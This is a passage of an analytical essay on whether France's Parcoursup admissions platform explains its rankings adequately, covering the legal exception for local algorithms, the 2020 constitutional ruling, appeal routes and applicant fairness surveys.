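Suppose a programme looks only at maths and French, which French schools mark out of 20. One applicant has 16 in maths and 12 in French, and another has 13 and 15.5. If the two subjects count equally, the first scores 14 and the second 14.25. If maths counts for 60%, the first scores 14.4 and the second 14, which reverses their order. The matching procedure uses whichever ranking the programme submits. If the programme weighted the subjects equally, the first applicant could read all of the national code and learn that the platform had followed the programme's ranking, but not why the programme had put her second.

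People who think explanation is the first step toward a fair process would therefore have to say which part needs explaining. The ministry could truthfully call the matching procedure open while applicants knew almost nothing about the stage that ranked them.

### A legal duty and its exception

Two articles of the French code on relations between the public and the administration would normally apply to the local rankings. The first entitles a person to request the rules of an algorithm that contributed to a decision about her and the main features of how the public body applied them. An implementing decree specifies that she can learn how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, the parameters and any weights applied to her case, and the operations it carried out. The second article requires public bodies to publish the rules of their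 main algorithms online.

A full answer, in which the applicant could check every figure, might be: "A spreadsheet produced a first ranking, which the commission then reviewed. The spreadsheet used the marks your school sent us, 16 in maths and 12 in French. Each counted for half, which gave you a score of 14."

The 2018 law treats both duties as met once applicants know they can ask for the criteria and methods used to assess them and "the pedagogical reasons that justify the decision". The stated purpose was to protect the secrecy of the commissions' deliberations. In effect, parliament replaced a right to an explanation of the calculation with something closer to a right to a justification of the decision.

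The students' union UNEF challenged the exception. According to the Conseil d'État (2020), the dispute arose after the University of La Réunion did not answer a request for its local algorithms and source code, which counted as a refusal. The union's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020) that secrecy was a distraction, because designing a ranking procedure is not part of deliberating about applicants.

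His argument holds for a commission that fixes its formula before it opens any files, because publishing that maths counts for 60% reveals nothing anyone said about an applicant. It is weaker if the commission runs the formula, dislikes the resulting ranking and changes the weights, because the final formula then reflects a discussion of particular applicants.

In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, largely upheld the exception. It accepted that secrecy protected the commissions' independence. It also reasoned that no decision may rest exclusively on an algorithm, since the commission and then the head of the institution must assess each application on its merits. It noted that refused applicants can ask how the programme ordered and weighted its general criteria, and what it added to them. The reply can include the criteria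 that an algorithm used.

But only applicants could obtain this information, and only after a decision. The court held that withholding it from everyone else once admissions were over would disproportionately restrict the public's right to hold officials to account, which the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man guarantees. Each institution must therefore publish a report afterwards stating the criteria it used and how far it relied on an algorithm.

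UNEF and the government both claimed victory. UNEF's press release *Parcoursup* (2020) announced the end of opacity and the publication of the algorithms. The government later told the Assemblée nationale that commissions do not have to reveal all the documents they use, including any algorithms. The government's reading is closer to the text, because a programme can publish its criteria without publishing a formula that anyone could run.

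The court also rejected the claim that the exception deprives applicants of an effective legal remedy, because they can still challenge a refusal in the administrative courts. This is the weakest part of the decision. An applicant who knows the criteria and weights can argue that they are unsuitable, and may be able to recalculate her own score. But if the spreadsheet turns scores into ranks incorrectly, she can't detect the error from the published criteria.

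Programmes have not fully met even the lighter duty to publish. The Comité éthique et scientifique found that 73% of the programmes in the 2025 round provided a report on the previous year. Another 15% had an evident reason not to: they were new or were apprenticeships that don't rank applicants. The remaining 12% gave no explanation. The reports vary in detail, and those from selective programmes don't state the simple criteria they use to refuse applicants, although the ministry expressly asks for them. The committee has been asking for this for eight years and now wants penalties for programmes that provide no report. In February 2026 Courbon and Gumbs recommended publishing the local algorithms themselves, along with any criterion that eliminates an applicant outright.

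### What happens after a refusal

Tajouri and colleagues describe two routes for people who are refused or left on a waiting list. One leads to a regional commission for access to higher education (CAES). They call this route an appeal and report about 23,000 appeals in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023.

The word "appeal" is misleading here because the commissions (CAES) don't re-examine the original ranking. According to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Bilan de la procédure d'admission 2025* (2025), they help people who have received no offer to find a programme close to their plans that still has room. An applicant whose file contained a wrong mark might get a place at another university through a CAES without anyone considering whether the first programme had made a mistake.

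The number of requests stayed fairly steady, with about 20,000 in 2024 and 22,235 in 2025, but the 2026 round started higher. By 11 July, when the main phase closed, 6,547 people had turned to a commission (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, *Tableau de bord*, 2026), compared with 4,559 at the same stage a year earlier (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, *Tableau de bord*, 2025). SNESUP-FSU (2026), a lecturers' union, counted 126,652 applicants still waiting for an offer on 11 July 2026, 27,350 more than in 2025.

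The official figures don't show how many requests led to a place. The ministry reports that only 38 school-leavers were still getting help at the end of the 2025 round, and that most people who asked found a solution through a commission or the later round for unfilled places. Subtracting 38 from 22,235 doesn't give the number of successes, because the 38 also excludes people who turned down a commission's proposal or gave up.

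Better figures exist for master's degrees, which have a separate platform, Mon Master. Recent graduates without a place can ask the regional head of education, the *recteur*, to find them one. The Comité éthique et scientifique reports that 9,180 did so in 2025 and that 5,298 of the requests were admissible. Officials sent universities 97,832 enquiries for these graduates, more than 18 for each admissible request. By 31 October, officials had closed 14% of the admissible cases. A case closes when the student accepts an offer, or receives three and accepts none, so at most about 740 people had obtained a place this way. The committee calls the result derisory and wants joint commissions of universities and officials to take over the search for places.

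The *recteur* has little power to do better. In December 2024 a Paris appeal court confirmed that the *recteur* must make an effort but need not achieve a result, because a university must agree before any offer takes effect. Students with a disability or disabling illness have a stronger right, since the *recteur* can order their enrolment. Even so, universities in the Paris region did not enrol 17 of the 62 students whom the *recteur* had assigned to them. People who base fairness on a real power to contest decisions could point out that most students had a procedure that could not compel a university to admit them, and that even the power to order enrolment did not always produce a place.

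The other route is to write to the programme or the university president and ask for reasons or admission. Tajouri and colleagues take their evidence on this from Allouch and Espagno-Abadie's book *Contester Parcoursup* (2024), which reports 500 to 1,000 such requests a year in a single department. Universities may send standard replies that their legal and academic staff have drafted in advance.

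Standard letters are understandable, because writing 1,000 individual replies at twenty minutes each would take more than 330 hours, and staff also have to teach. But a standard letter could still explain the decision. A programme that ranks applicants with a spreadsheet could use it to add each applicant's marks, the weights and the score to the letter. This would take almost no extra time, and it would give applicants the explanation that parliament exempted universities from providing.

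### Ranked 140th for 100 places

Even that letter would leave out the effect of other applicants. A university programme has no fixed cutoff, because an applicant's result depends on who else applies and what they decide to do. This effect matters less in a bank, where the loan applicant needed a score below 0.6, whoever else applied that week.

Suppose a programme has 100 places and 900 applicants, and ranks one of them 140th. She will get an offer if at least 40 of the 139 people ahead of her go elsewhere, so the same file and rank could get her in or not, depending on what those people choose. Her position isn't hopeless. The Comité éthique et scientifique estimates that in 98% of programmes, fewer than half of the applicants would accept an offer if they got one. If half of the people at the top of this list accepted, offers would reach roughly the 200th applicant.

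Whether the 140th applicant gets an offer on the first day also depends on how far the programme overbooks, meaning how many more offers it sends out than it has places. With the usual ceiling of 20%, it can call 120 people that day, so she has to wait. With special permission to go to 50%, it can call 150, and she gets an offer at once. Some popular programmes don't overbook, and the committee found that a few of them end up with empty places because people further down the list lose heart and leave. Scholarship quotas can also change the order. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur estimates that in 2025 they were decisive for about 17,000 scholarship holders. An accurate account of why the 140th applicant got no offer may therefore have to mention her marks, the programme's weights, the quotas, the overbooking rate and other applicants' choices.

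A counterfactual explanation is much less useful as advice in university admissions than in lending, because a bank can lend to everyone who reaches the income it names, while a programme has a fixed number of places. Suppose an applicant scored 14.2 and the last person to get an offer scored 14.3. The programme could truthfully tell her that 14.4 would have been enough, but if she applies again next year with 14.4, the last offer may go to someone with 14.7. If a programme with 100 places gave similar advice to 200 people and all of them followed it, at least half would still be refused.

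There is also no single reason for a rank. Of the 139 people ahead of her, perhaps 80 beat her because of their maths and 59 because of their French. Sceptics about explanation would recognise this problem, since the main reason again depends on whom the programme compares her with. But the problem is limited here, because she can check her own score from her marks and the weights. She doesn't know how scores correspond to ranks, but the programme can tell her without revealing anyone's file: "You scored 14.2 and came 140th. The last offer went to the person ranked 133rd, who scored 14.3."

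She needs the same figures to know whether a mistake mattered. If her school sent in 12 for maths instead of 13, and maths counts for 60%, correcting the mistake raises her score to 14.8, which would have been enough. But the programme may have filled its places by then. A lecture course can probably seat one more student, but the committee notes that some technical programmes are limited by their workshops and can't take even one student over capacity. For those programmes, a review helps only while they are still making offers.

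Parcoursup already gives applicants some of this information. They can see their position on a waiting list, how far down the list offers went in earlier years, and what kinds of applicant got offers the year before. One popular law degree, for instance, "regularly" made offers to people with an average above 14 and "rarely" to those with 12. In the 2025 round, applicants turned 14.5 million times to a tool for estimating their chances. This information helps them decide where to apply, but it describes last year's results and doesn't show them the rule that a commission is applying now.

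### What applicants were asking

Tajouri and colleagues argue that official accounts of Parcoursup fail because they don't address the concerns of rejected applicants. The technical account describes how the matching algorithm works, but people wanted to know which courses were sensible choices for them. Showing that the system complies with the law, as the legal account does, doesn't answer the complaint that good students had been turned away. Many people also wanted to talk to someone who had read their file.

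One case from Allouch and Espagno-Abadie's book shows what a proper answer might have included. A student with a respectable record was refused admission to a master's in notarial law. She had done internships in the field and thought the programme had ignored them. A director of a law master's told the researchers that selection in practice depended on grades, although the rules forbid this. The platform records that a refused applicant's level was "satisfactory", while those admitted were "excellent". If her programme also selected on grades, she could not tell from the recorded reason whether anyone had considered her internships. Nor could she learn that selection had depended on grades, the one fact that would have given her grounds for a challenge.

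Another possibility is that no explanation satisfies people who are refused something scarce. On this view, applicants ask for reasons because they want a place, and would reject any explanation if they were still refused.

In the official 2025 survey of school pupils, 76% found the admissions procedure clear and 53% found it transparent, but only 34% found it fair, and 84% found it stressful. Since 94% of them had accepted an offer, being refused everywhere can't explain why so few thought the process fair. Disappointment may still be part of the reason, because many had probably missed their first choice. In the 2023 survey, 83% called the experience stressful. In 2019, 27% of students called the platform unfair, but that figure isn't comparable with the 34%, because people who don't call something fair may not call it unfair either.

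The German experiment with official letters also counts against the alternative. Readers gave higher fairness ratings when told that the daycare centres were full, though they had not lost a place themselves.

Neither source settles the matter. Tajouri and colleagues don't either, because they could not compare refused applicants who got the standard letter with any who got a full answer. A department that receives 800 requests a year could find out by sending half of those applicants their scores, the weights and the cut-off. It should count the errors applicants find as well as ask how satisfied they are.

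Their account is most convincing about complaints about merit, which can be more precise than a general sense of deserving better. French schools don't mark to a common standard, so a 14 from a strict school may represent better work than a 15 from a generous one. The Comité éthique et scientifique considers harmonising marks indispensable, and Courbon and Gumbs suggest offering programmes a method that compares pupils with their class average. An applicant who learned that a programme had ranked her on raw marks could make this objection herself, and telling her that the ranking was legal would not answer it.

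The alternative is more convincing when the complaint is about a shortage of places. The committee found that 11.1% of new school-leavers in the Paris region received no offer in 2025, compared with 5.8% elsewhere, and traced the gap mainly to a shortage of vocational and technical courses. If the Paris region had matched the rest of the country, 7,300 more of its school-leavers would have received an offer. Programmes could fully explain their rankings to those 7,300 people, but only the authorities that decide how many places to fund could address their complaint.
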